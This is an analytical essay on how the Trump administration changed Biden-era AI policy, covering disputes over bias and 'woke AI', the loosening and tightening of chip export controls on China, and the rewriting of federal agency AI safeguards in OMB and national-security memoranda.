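Critics of equity rules have a serious argument, because making software fair involves choices that statistics cannot settle. Suppose a landlord's program screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second would fail to pay the rent. The program flags 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and in each group 80 per cent of those flagged would fail to pay. By that measure it treats the groups alike. But it wrongly flags 8 of the 60 reliable tenants in the first group, or 13 per cent, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5 per cent. To equalise those error rates, the developer would usually have to apply different standards to the two groups or make the program less accurate, and people disagree about whether that would be fair.

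Jungherr and Rauchfleisch do not write as opponents of efforts to reduce AI bias, but they accept that these efforts raise the question of who decides what a fair picture of the world is. Biden's officials took a position on this question in the Blueprint, which covers unjustified differences in outcomes as well as in treatment. Many conservatives reject that approach, known as disparate impact, in civil-rights law generally and did not want it built into software.

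Critics have less evidence for the charge of censorship. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about moderating and suppressing content, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. His request shows his suspicion but is not evidence that officials coerced anyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* notes that the order did not restrict free speech. Critics can reply that officials may press companies without writing a rule. The Biden administration also announced in 2022 that it would develop purchasing guidance to prevent algorithmic bias, and Trump later used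 government purchasing for the opposite purpose.

Defenders answer that a test for bias is often just a test of whether the software works. In 2022 Biden's officials planned a "nondiscrimination quality control standard" for programs that estimate house prices. If such a program has learned from prices depressed by past discrimination, it may give the lender too low a value for a house. The officials also cited students falsely accused of cheating and people arrested for crimes they had not committed. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of Biden's science office, told the Inquirer that people would need such protections before they adopted the AI tools businesses were developing.

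One of Trump's own examples supports this argument. Checking whether a model will celebrate the achievements of every race but one requires sending it matching requests about different races and comparing the answers. That is a disparity test, which the Blueprint also recommends. The two sides disagree mainly about which disparities a developer should correct. Defenders are less convincing when they say that opponents gave this work its partisan label, because Biden's officials had promoted it as equity policy from the start.

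### Trump's own safeguards

Trump had signed an order on similar subjects near the end of his first term. *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (White House, 2020) gave civilian agencies nine principles for their use of AI. The first required them to respect the law on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Others covered accuracy, safety, transparency and accountability. Agencies had to test their systems regularly against the principles, audit their safeguards, and be able to switch off a system that broke the rules. They also had to bring existing systems into line or plan to retire them.

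These duties overlap with those that Biden later imposed on agencies, but Trump wrote about "American values" and public trust and did not mention equity, bias or race. Biden kept the 2020 order, and a statutory note reprinted by CustomsMobile shows that Congress later told the budget office to consider the order's principles when writing guidance on AI. In Trump's second term, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), which explains his order to review everything done under Biden's Order 14110, listed the 2020 order among his achievements. Trump also described the "woke AI" order as building on it.

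So Trump did not object to every mention of civil rights in AI policy. The history of the 2020 order also fits the idea that neutral language helps a safeguard last, but he might have kept it for other reasons. The order was his own, and it required less than Biden's policies did. It did not require tests for disparities between groups, placed no direct duties on private companies, and left many details to later guidance. A better comparison would be a Biden policy whose language changed while its contents stayed the same. The 2025 replacements for Biden's budget-office memoranda come closer to that, because they kept some safeguards under new names.

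### Does the wording change support?

A survey experiment could measure the effect of wording directly. Researchers would describe the same AI rule as a matter of fairness, safety or national security to randomly assigned groups of Republicans and Democrats, then compare their support. No published experiment seems to have done this for AI rules, so the evidence comes from ordinary surveys, where questions that differ in wording also differ in other ways.

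Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,756 Americans in the first week of March 2024, about a week after Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. Respondents rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how important four features were when choosing an AI service.

| Feature of an AI service | Average rating in the United States |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | 6.02 |
| Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 |
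| Reducing bias to ensure fairness | 5.54 |
| Encouraging positive values through an aspirational view of society | 4.55 |

Even in a survey taken just after the Gemini episode, Americans rated reducing bias almost as highly as safety. They gave much lower ratings to software that portrays society as it ought to be. Across the American and German samples, supporters of the Democrats and the Greens rated all four features, including accuracy, higher than other respondents did, so the word "fairness" cannot explain the whole party gap. The survey asked about choosing a product, and people may answer differently about a law.

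When asked about government rules for AI, Republicans show little sign of objecting to the word "bias". The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports a survey from July 2025, the month of the "woke AI" order. Respondents considered a proposal to make AI programs that take important decisions pass a government test before use. The test would check for biased decisions, security weaknesses and breaches of regulations. According to the University of Maryland, 84 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats were in favour. Government Technology reported that 82 per cent of Republicans and 78 per cent of Democrats supported government audits of programs already in use. Because the testing question combined bias with security, some Republicans may have supported the proposal for the security part alone.

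Other polls with different wording also found support in both parties. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025) found that 62 per cent of voters in March 2025 wanted strict rules to make AI "safe and fair" even if these slowed innovation. Most Republicans favoured regulation. TIME reported that both parties' voters supported some limits on AI development for the sake of safety and national security.

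The parties were further apart on some broader questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a Fox News poll (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

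AI ethics therefore seems to have a stronger partisan meaning for politicians than for voters, and the survey of local officials is consistent with this. A president could still benefit from the signal if the activists, donors and commentators who follow AI policy noticed it.

### Cause or justification?

Republicans gave two kinds of reason for reversing Biden's policy, and the emphasis changed from one document to the next.

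| Document | Cost, innovation or government control | Ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Republican Party platform, July 2024 | Biden's order hinders innovation | It imposes left-wing ideas |
| White House, Order 14148, 20 January 2025 | No complaint specific to AI | Opens with diversity programmes, without mentioning AI |
| White House, Order 14179, 23 January 2025 | Existing policies are barriers to innovation | AI must be free from ideological bias |
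| White House summary of Order 14179 | The main reason, repeated several times | One sentence on bias and social agendas |
| White House, Order 14319, July 2025 | Government should hesitate to regulate private models | The main reason |

The Council on Foreign Relations identified the same two complaints in January 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that Order 14179 did not name the policies that were holding AI back, which makes the complaint about innovation hard to check. Politicians also choose reasons that sound good to their audience, so these documents cannot settle what motivated Trump, and his administration's actions are better evidence.

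Cost and deregulation explain the end of the reporting duty for developers of the most powerful models. According to Axios, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had objected to rules based on the amount of computing used in training because it thought they would make it hard for small companies to compete. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen, a Trump supporter, warned against "onerous regulations" while China moved ahead, and neither objection was about equity.

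But a wish to cut costs does not explain the "woke AI" order, which created new duties for companies. It is also a weak explanation for why Trump revoked the racial-equity order that the Blueprint cited, since that order regulated federal agencies and placed few demands on AI developers.

The repeal of Order 14110 also looked partly like a signal. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told the Inquirer that the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded". Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale, welcomed the new administration but declined to say what in the order was harmful, and strongly agreed with parts of it. Still, the repeal had a practical effect, because it ended the duty to report on powerful models, which had been in force until then.

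Biden had put that duty and his civil-rights programme in the same order. Opponents of either therefore had a reason to want the whole order repealed, and Trump could satisfy both groups by repealing it. The repeal alone doesn't show which objection mattered more.

Trump would probably have revoked Biden's AI order even without its equity language. He revoked dozens of Biden's other orders on the same day, and influential investors disliked this one for other reasons. The partisan meaning of AI ethics better explains what his administration did next. Officials could have reissued the civil-rights tasks in the neutral terms of Trump's 2020 order. Instead they moved against disparate-impact rules across the government, and Trump made opposition to "woke AI" a condition of federal contracts. By contrast, they kept the AI Safety Institute but removed the word "safety" from its name.

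## Whether chip export controls survived a president who wanted to loosen them

Trump's officials rarely treated the chip controls as a symbol of the other party. His first administration had started them, and in his second he objected mostly because he wanted American companies to earn more in China. He also had the legal power to loosen the controls almost overnight. In 2025 and 2026 his officials blocked sales of one Nvidia chip to China and then allowed them, allowed sales of a much faster chip there, left a global licensing rule unenforced for eighteen months, and finally restricted the renting of chips abroad.

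Some parts of the controls came through this unchanged and others did not. An export control has five layers, which a president can change separately:

- the authority, which is the statute that lets the government restrict exports;
- the agency that writes the rules and decides on licences;
- the licence requirement, which defines the products, destinations and customers for which a seller needs permission;
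- the threshold, the performance figure at which a chip comes under control;
- the review policy, which tells officials how to treat applications, for instance with a presumption of denial or case by case.

A licence requirement can be strict on paper and still stop nothing, if officials approve every application.

### What Trump inherited

The rule BIS issued on 7 October 2022 required a licence to sell a chip to China if the chip scored at least 4,800 for processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score was the number of operations the chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the links, called the new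 version the A800 and went on selling to China.

BIS closed that gap in its rules of 17 October 2023, which took effect a month later. It dropped the test of link speed, so a score of 4,800, now called total processing performance (TPP), was enough on its own to bring a chip under the controls. It set lower limits for chips with high performance for their size, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips. It also required a licence to supply the chips to any company headquartered in China, even for delivery to Singapore. A companion rule extended the limits on chipmaking equipment, which had covered China and Macau, to 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

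Nvidia adapted again with the H20. Its TPP was about 2,370, less than half the main limit, but it had very fast memory, which helps more with running a model than with training one. Biden left office without restricting it.

Biden's last chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. It would have sorted countries into three tiers and required licences to export advanced chips worldwide, as well as the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS added exceptions meant to ease exports to countries that raised no security concern. Companies had until 15 May to comply, so Trump would decide whether to enforce the rule.

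### Blocking and releasing the H20

Trump's first important decision on chips was stricter than anything Biden had done. In April 2025 his officials told Nvidia by letter, without issuing a public rule, that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with equally fast memory or interconnects. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use.

In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences after all, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. The licence requirement stayed in place, so a later administration could go back to refusing licences without writing a new rule.

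### A rule that was law but not enforced

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply, and that it had told its staff not to enforce it. Nvidia had opposed the rule, and the department now agreed that it would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier. Kharon, a sanctions and trade-risk analysis company, noted that BIS issued three warnings about China at the same time. One advised that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break American law. Another listed 11 warning signs of smuggling, and the third warned that training AI models for Chinese military intelligence might require a licence, even on rented machines.

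The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, although many people took the announcement for a repeal. The department wrote on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF it wrote "initiated". A year later, GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect. The department argued that its press release had merely begun a longer process. GAO replied that a blanket instruction not to enforce a rule was a final decision and itself counted as a rule. The department therefore had to submit the instruction to Congress, which could have voted to overturn it.

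BIS tried to replace the Diffusion Rule. It sent a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An earlier government notice had described the plan as a more streamlined way to export American AI technology securely.

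BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept two pieces, an exception for companies that manufacture chips and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign chips made with American technology. For the previous eighteen months, the Diffusion Rule had stayed in the regulations without practical effect, so a reader who checked only the regulations would have counted it as a Biden policy that Trump had kept.

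### The H200 and the government's 25 per cent

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200. This was a much larger step than releasing the H20, because the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800 and more than six times that of the H20.

BIS put the decision into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. It did not raise the limit at which a chip needs a licence. Instead, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it created a second limit for the review policy. Applications to send chips to China would get case-by-case review if the chips had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Until then officials had presumed that they would refuse. Exporters had to meet several conditions:

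- the chip was already on sale in the United States, and exports would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers;
- shipments to China and Macau would not exceed half of what the company had shipped for use in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory would test samples from each shipment in the United States;
- the buyer would screen its own customers, and the exporter would list remote users from China, Russia and six other places;
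- the sale would not break the existing bans on military uses and users.

Officials could still refuse an application that met every condition. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. The presumption of denial remained for more powerful chips and for Chinese companies' operations abroad, so a Chinese cloud company could seek H200s for a data centre in Shanghai on better terms than for one in Malaysia.

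Trump had also said that 25 per cent of the sales would go to the government. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export-control act forbids fees for considering a licence application, which may be why he collected the money as an import tariff. On 14 January he imposed a 25 per cent tariff on chips in two narrow performance bands that match Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but BIS required testing in the United States, so they had to be imported there before going to China. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the tariff exempted chips for American data centres but applied to chips passing through on their way to other countries.

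Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the change in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that supervised H200 sales would strengthen American technology companies. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, disagreed. Its *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the chips would help Chinese developers train better models in the short term without slowing China's effort to replace American chips. It also warns that the conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China.

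### Chinese companies outside China

When BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, it moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign operations into the rule's new worldwide requirement. Four months later it said it would not enforce the new requirements. That left exporters unsure whether, for example, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary still needed a licence for Nvidia's best chips, which BIS may not have intended.

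BIS answered on 31 May 2026 with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which stated that the requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that BIS was only clarifying requirements "in place since 2023". But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* said that the administration had "left the door open" over the previous year, and that nobody knew how many chips had gone through.

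The January 2026 rule supports the official account in one respect. In that rule, BIS said it would keep presuming denial of licences for Chinese companies outside China, which would make little sense if no licences were needed. But exporters doubted the requirement for a year, so it probably restrained them less than one they understood would have. BIS also told data centres that otherwise followed the rules that they could keep using chips they already had.

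The restored requirement was tougher in one way than the 2023 original, under which an exporter broke the rule only if it knew the customer was Chinese. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the provision now in force has no such condition, so BIS can penalise an exporter that made an honest mistake.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

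Chinese companies barred from buying the best chips could still rent them. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet did not count as an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House's January 2026 bill on remote access would have given BIS clear power over such services, but it had not become law when BIS acted in November.

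BIS avoided the problem by controlling the hardware. Under the rule in force since 19 November 2026, a company needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't stay below the limit by spreading the chips over several sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

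The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. All five countries had been in the second tier of Biden's Diffusion Rule, so BIS restored part of that rule in the document that abolished it. The restrictions on renting went further than any rule Biden had put into force.

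BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

The timing suggests that a scandal at Nvidia may have hastened the rule. Jensen Huang had resigned as the company's chief executive a week earlier over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Nvidia reinstated Huang later that month, and he has said that the company complied with the export controls. The scandal is unlikely to be the only cause, since Wiley describes the rule as long-awaited and BIS had already asked H200 exporters in January to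 list their customers' remote users.

### Which layers changed

| Layer | When Trump returned, January 2025 | December 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The same act | Unchanged |
| Agency | BIS writes rules and handles licences | BIS handles licences; the Treasury and National Security Council wrote the latest rule | Partly moved to the White House and Treasury |
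| Licence requirement | China and Chinese companies abroad; a worldwide system due in May | China and Chinese companies abroad, five more countries and some data centres; no worldwide system | Wider for China, narrower than Biden planned elsewhere |
| Threshold for a licence | TPP of 4,800, lower for dense chips | The same, with the H20 added by letter | Slightly tighter |
| Review policy for China | Presumption of denial for the strongest chips | Case by case below a TPP of 21,000, presumption of denial above it | Looser |

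Trump loosened the chip export controls on China mainly by changing the licence review policy, which is the part of the controls a president can change most easily. Outsiders also find it the hardest part to monitor, because companies' licence applications are confidential.

BIS also loosened a related control. In September 2025 it extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The extension was in force for six weeks. After Trump met Xi in South Korea, BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November, according to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). In return, China agreed to suspend new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

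### Reversal or adjustment?

People who call this a reversal can point out that review policy decides what China receives. When Trump took office, the best Nvidia chip that a Chinese company could lawfully import was the H20. A year later, it could apply for one with more than six times the processing performance. Matt Pottinger, who served in Trump's first administration, told the House in January that Congress should "reverse the policy" and set durable limits. Tightening the rules later cannot undo a delivery, which BIS accepted in May when it let data centres keep their chips. Trump also took a share of the revenue and traded one control for rare earths, which gave the government financial and diplomatic reasons to relax controls that Biden had justified by military risk.

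The opposing case is that Trump changed one rule in a system that he otherwise kept and in places extended. Every advanced chip that needed a licence for China in January 2025 still needed one in December 2026. His officials added the H20 to the licensing requirement, warned companies against using Huawei's chips and restricted rented computing. They also refused to open the Chinese market to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on the rules, sees a clear but uneven long-term trend towards broader controls since October 2022. In addition, as chips improve, a fixed performance limit covers a growing share of ordinary ones each year, so any administration would eventually have had to revise it or accept a much wider ban.

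That last argument is weaker than it looks, because Biden's officials were trying to deny China the previous generation of chips as well as the latest one. The A100 was already two years old when they restricted it in October 2022, and its successor was just reaching customers. Trump's policy of selling the H200 while withholding Blackwell is therefore looser, even after allowing for progress in chips.

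Low H200 sales are not evidence of continuity either. They were low largely because Beijing chose to keep them low, and US rules would have permitted far more.

Trump reversed the policy on second-tier chips but kept the rest of the system. This is evidence that the controls can survive a president who dislikes part of them, but only weak evidence that they would survive one who wants to abolish them, because Trump never tried to do that.

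### How the explanations fared

Legal form accounts well for the difference between layers, since the statutory power survived while the treatment of particular chips changed. The exemption from public comment let BIS put both the January and the November rules into force on the day of publication. Legal form does not explain why one of those rules was looser and the other tighter, or why BIS took eighteen months to remove the Diffusion Rule when it could have done so in a day.

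If organised interests decide the outcome, Nvidia's opposition should have weakened the controls, and for a while it seemed to. The company got its way on the Diffusion Rule, the H20 and the H200. But it did not get permission to sell Blackwell chips in China, and the November rule made some of its foreign sales harder. That rule also counts against the claim that career staff at BIS preserved Biden's policy. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, so it should have been looser if BIS staff had been the main source of strictness.

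The party behind a chip export rule explains little about whether Trump kept it. The Commerce Department put "Biden-era" in the title of its announcement on the Diffusion Rule and called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Biden's officials had also written the 2023 licence requirement, but Trump's Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the same department, defended it without mentioning Biden. The department seems to have attached Biden's name to the rule it had already decided to drop.

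Rivalry with China explains why the loosening was limited better than it explains why the controls were loosened at all. It fits the continued ban on the best chips, the move against rented computing, and Kessler's defence of H200 sales as a way to strengthen America. But the trade over rare earths shows that a rival that can withhold something the US needs can also force it to relax a control. The rivalry explanation mainly covers why politicians would be strict with China, and leaves out China's ability to punish the US for strict controls.

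By early December, leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the chip measures in the pending defence bill, according to Faisal. The bill would temporarily ban Blackwell-class sales by statute, so Trump could not lift the ban during that period by telling BIS to review applications differently. Under the January version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, he would keep much more discretion over H200-class chips.

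## Whether safeguards on government AI were removed or renamed

Trump changed the chip controls piece by piece and left most of their text in place, but he replaced whole documents on the government's own use of AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced M-24-10, Biden's memo on civilian agencies' use of AI, with M-25-21. In June 2026 Trump rescinded NSM-25, Biden's memorandum on military and intelligence AI, and signed NSPM-11. Whether the safeguards in Biden's documents survived in substance depends on the wording of the replacements and on how agencies applied them.

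### One category instead of two

Under Biden, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) defined two categories of risky AI. "Rights-impacting" AI could significantly affect someone's civil rights, privacy or access to things such as housing, credit and public services. "Safety-impacting" AI could significantly affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. Agencies had to follow minimum practices for both, and additional ones for rights-impacting AI.

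Trump's officials merged the rights and safety categories in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025). AI now counts as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that a long list of uses qualifies, including identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients, assessing asylum seekers and deciding who gets benefits.

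*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, a law-journal article by Friedler and Selbst (2025), finds that the two memos cover largely the same systems. The new list of presumed uses omits election infrastructure and many uses in education, such as detecting cheating and monitoring students online.

| Duty on agencies | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a yearly inventory of AI uses | Required | Kept |
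| Appoint a chief AI officer | Required | Kept |
| Test a system before using it | Required | Kept |
| Assess its impact, with an independent review | Required | Kept, in less detail |
| Monitor it, train staff and provide human oversight | Required | Kept |
| Offer human review and appeals | Where practicable | Kept, "when appropriate" |
| Stop using a system that breaks the rules | Required | Kept |
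| Compare its performance across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | Removed |
| Reduce harmful bias as well as unlawful discrimination | Required for rights-impacting AI | Removed; unlawful discrimination only |
| Tell people when AI leads to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI | Removed |
| Let people choose a human instead | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Removed, except in some pilots |

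The biggest cuts concern bias. Suppose an agency's fraud detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest applicants in one ethnic group and 6 per cent in another. Under M-24-10, the agency had to look for such a gap and check whether the software could be using a stand-in for ethnicity, such as a postcode. It also had to reduce any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias". Under M-25-21, the agency must monitor the system, where feasible, for effects that may violate civil-rights law, but it has no explicit duty to compare groups.

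Much therefore depends on what officials consider unlawful. Later in April 2025, Trump rejected disparate impact, the doctrine most likely to apply to a case like this. Friedler and Selbst also note that the memo no longer contains the words "equity" and "bias". But "fairness" remains in a list of risks, and impact assessments must still describe any plans to prevent unlawful discrimination.

Trump's officials kept the requirement that agencies offer a human review and an appeal when appropriate, but the loss of notice weakens it because applicants who do not know that software was involved have less reason to ask for either. Other laws may require an agency to explain a refusal, though not necessarily to mention AI. Friedler and Selbst see the change as part of a move from individual rights towards risk regulation, in which an agency manages a system's overall risk and the people it affects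 have less say.

The reasons for other cuts are harder to tell. The new memo has about 9,700 words, a third fewer than the old one, and some of the missing text was repetitive. Biden's officials had told agencies to show that AI suited a task better than the alternatives, and not to use it unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. Trump's officials ask for a comparison with existing processes and say that agencies must stop using AI if they cannot properly reduce its risks. The new memo gives agencies more room to move fast, though a careful agency could do much the same work under either.

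Trump's officials also exempted pilot programmes from the minimum practices if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer. Agencies should still apply the practices to pilots where feasible and let people opt out when possible. The memo does not define how small or short a pilot must be.

### The case for continuity

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) argued that the continuity was "more striking than the change". It pointed to the retained chief AI officers, governance boards, inventories and risk practices, and to a second new memo, M-25-22, which kept most of Biden's principles for buying AI. M-25-22 also requires vendors to get an agency's permission before using its unpublished data to train products for other customers, a protection that the memo added.

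The texts support this reading for how agencies govern AI, but much less for what agencies owe the people affected. Brookings does not discuss the removal of comparisons between groups, individual notice and the opt-out, all among the most direct protections for individuals in M-24-10. It also presents public disclosure of waivers as a new requirement, although M-24-10 already referred to publication requirements for them.

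Friedler and Selbst report those losses and still find the continuity surprising. Friedler worked in Biden's science office and contributed to M-24-10, and may be inclined to see its legacy as lasting, but the overlap between the texts is easy to verify. They attribute the continuity mainly to practical need. A principle such as "AI should be safe" is too general to guide a veterans' hospital or a wildlife agency, and OMB cannot write separate rules for thousands of systems. Any administration that wants agencies to use AI consistently needs guidance more specific than principles but general enough to cover many systems.

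The paper also mentions staff continuity. Lynne Parker worked on AI policy in the White House under Trump, then Biden, then Trump again. OMB had also already taken public comments on the first memo, as Congress required, and had little reason to repeat the work.

Statutes also explain part of the pattern. Congress told OMB in 2020 to write guidance on agencies' use of AI, including ways to mitigate bias, and in 2022 it required agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. Trump's officials therefore could not withdraw M-24-10 without replacing it. But the statutes left them free to decide how much an agency must do about bias, and they chose to do little more than repeat existing law.

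The rewrite is also a fairer test of partisan coding than Trump's own 2020 order, because this time he inherited the safeguards from an opponent. It removed the duties on equity and bias but kept testing and oversight duties that involved a similar amount of paperwork. Partisan coding predicts that result, but it does not explain why the rewrite also dropped the notice and opt-out duties, which had little to do with race or equity. Trump's officials may have cut those because they slow agencies down or help people refuse AI altogether.

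### What agencies had done by April 2026

Under M-25-21, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for each high-impact use or stop using the system. The Biden policy it replaced had set a deadline of 1 December 2024, 16 months earlier.

Agencies' use of AI grew quickly in the meantime. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory, up from 1,757 the year before. Better reporting accounts for some of the increase. NASA alone listed 425 uses, a rise of roughly 2,260 per cent.

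For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. Two high-impact uses at the State Department met some requirements, but their entries had no information about appeals. NASA's only high-impact use still lacked an independent review.

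Some agencies instead reclassified AI systems as not high-impact, which freed them from the minimum practices. The Energy Department did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. These decisions may well be right, since a general office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the agency that wants to use a system also decides whether the safeguards apply to it. FedScoop reported that the amount of work agencies put into that decision varied across their compliance plans.

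The largest gaps were in law enforcement. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 86 law-enforcement uses at the Department of Homeland Security and 170 at the Justice Department. Homeland Security classed 35 of its law-enforcement uses as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match them against a biometric database. Before the deadline, MeriTalk reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment.

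Neither department had posted an updated inventory when FedScoop checked in April, nor had the departments of Transportation, Commerce, or Health and Human Services. Homeland Security had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, and a department can complete an assessment without publishing it. Still, the public evidence of compliance is weakest in the agencies where AI is most likely to help the government identify, track or detain someone.

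This record is not evidence that Biden's version would have worked better. His minimum practices had been binding for only seven weeks when he left office, and OMB could grant agencies an extra year for systems that were hard to bring into compliance. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the overlap between the memos had given agencies about two years to prepare, and he took the overlap as a sign that support for such guardrails crosses party lines. That support does seem to extend to testing and training, but less so to the bias duties that Trump's officials removed.

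### NSM-25 and NSPM-11

M-24-10 and M-25-21 do not cover national security systems, which Biden addressed in NSM-25 (October 2024) and a companion framework. The framework listed what agencies could not do with AI and which uses needed extra care. Trump's replacement, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which would include the framework.

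| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework, October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | A specific list | No such list; a general ban on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| Human oversight | Humans kept in nuclear decisions; oversight of high-impact uses | Commanders accountable; systems "controllable" |
| Testing | Impact assessments and realistic tests for high-impact uses | Tests of security and function; common methods due in 120 days |
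| Civil liberties | Minimum practices, including against discrimination | Compliance with the Constitution and existing law |
| Vendor contracts | Simpler purchasing | No vendor able to disable a system; contracts ended for repeated breaches |
| Autonomous weapons | Existing directive left in place | New version due in 90 days |

Biden's framework barred agencies from tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, and from inferring someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone. It also forbade removing humans from decisions critical to a president's use of nuclear weapons. The framework was less strict in practice than it looked, because officials could waive some of the minimum practices and the public had few ways to check on secret systems. But an intelligence analyst or a lawyer could still compare a proposed use with the list of banned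 uses.

Trump's general ban is harder to apply. It prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which officials were already forbidden to conduct. The ban on "ideological bias" is new, but the memorandum does not define the term.

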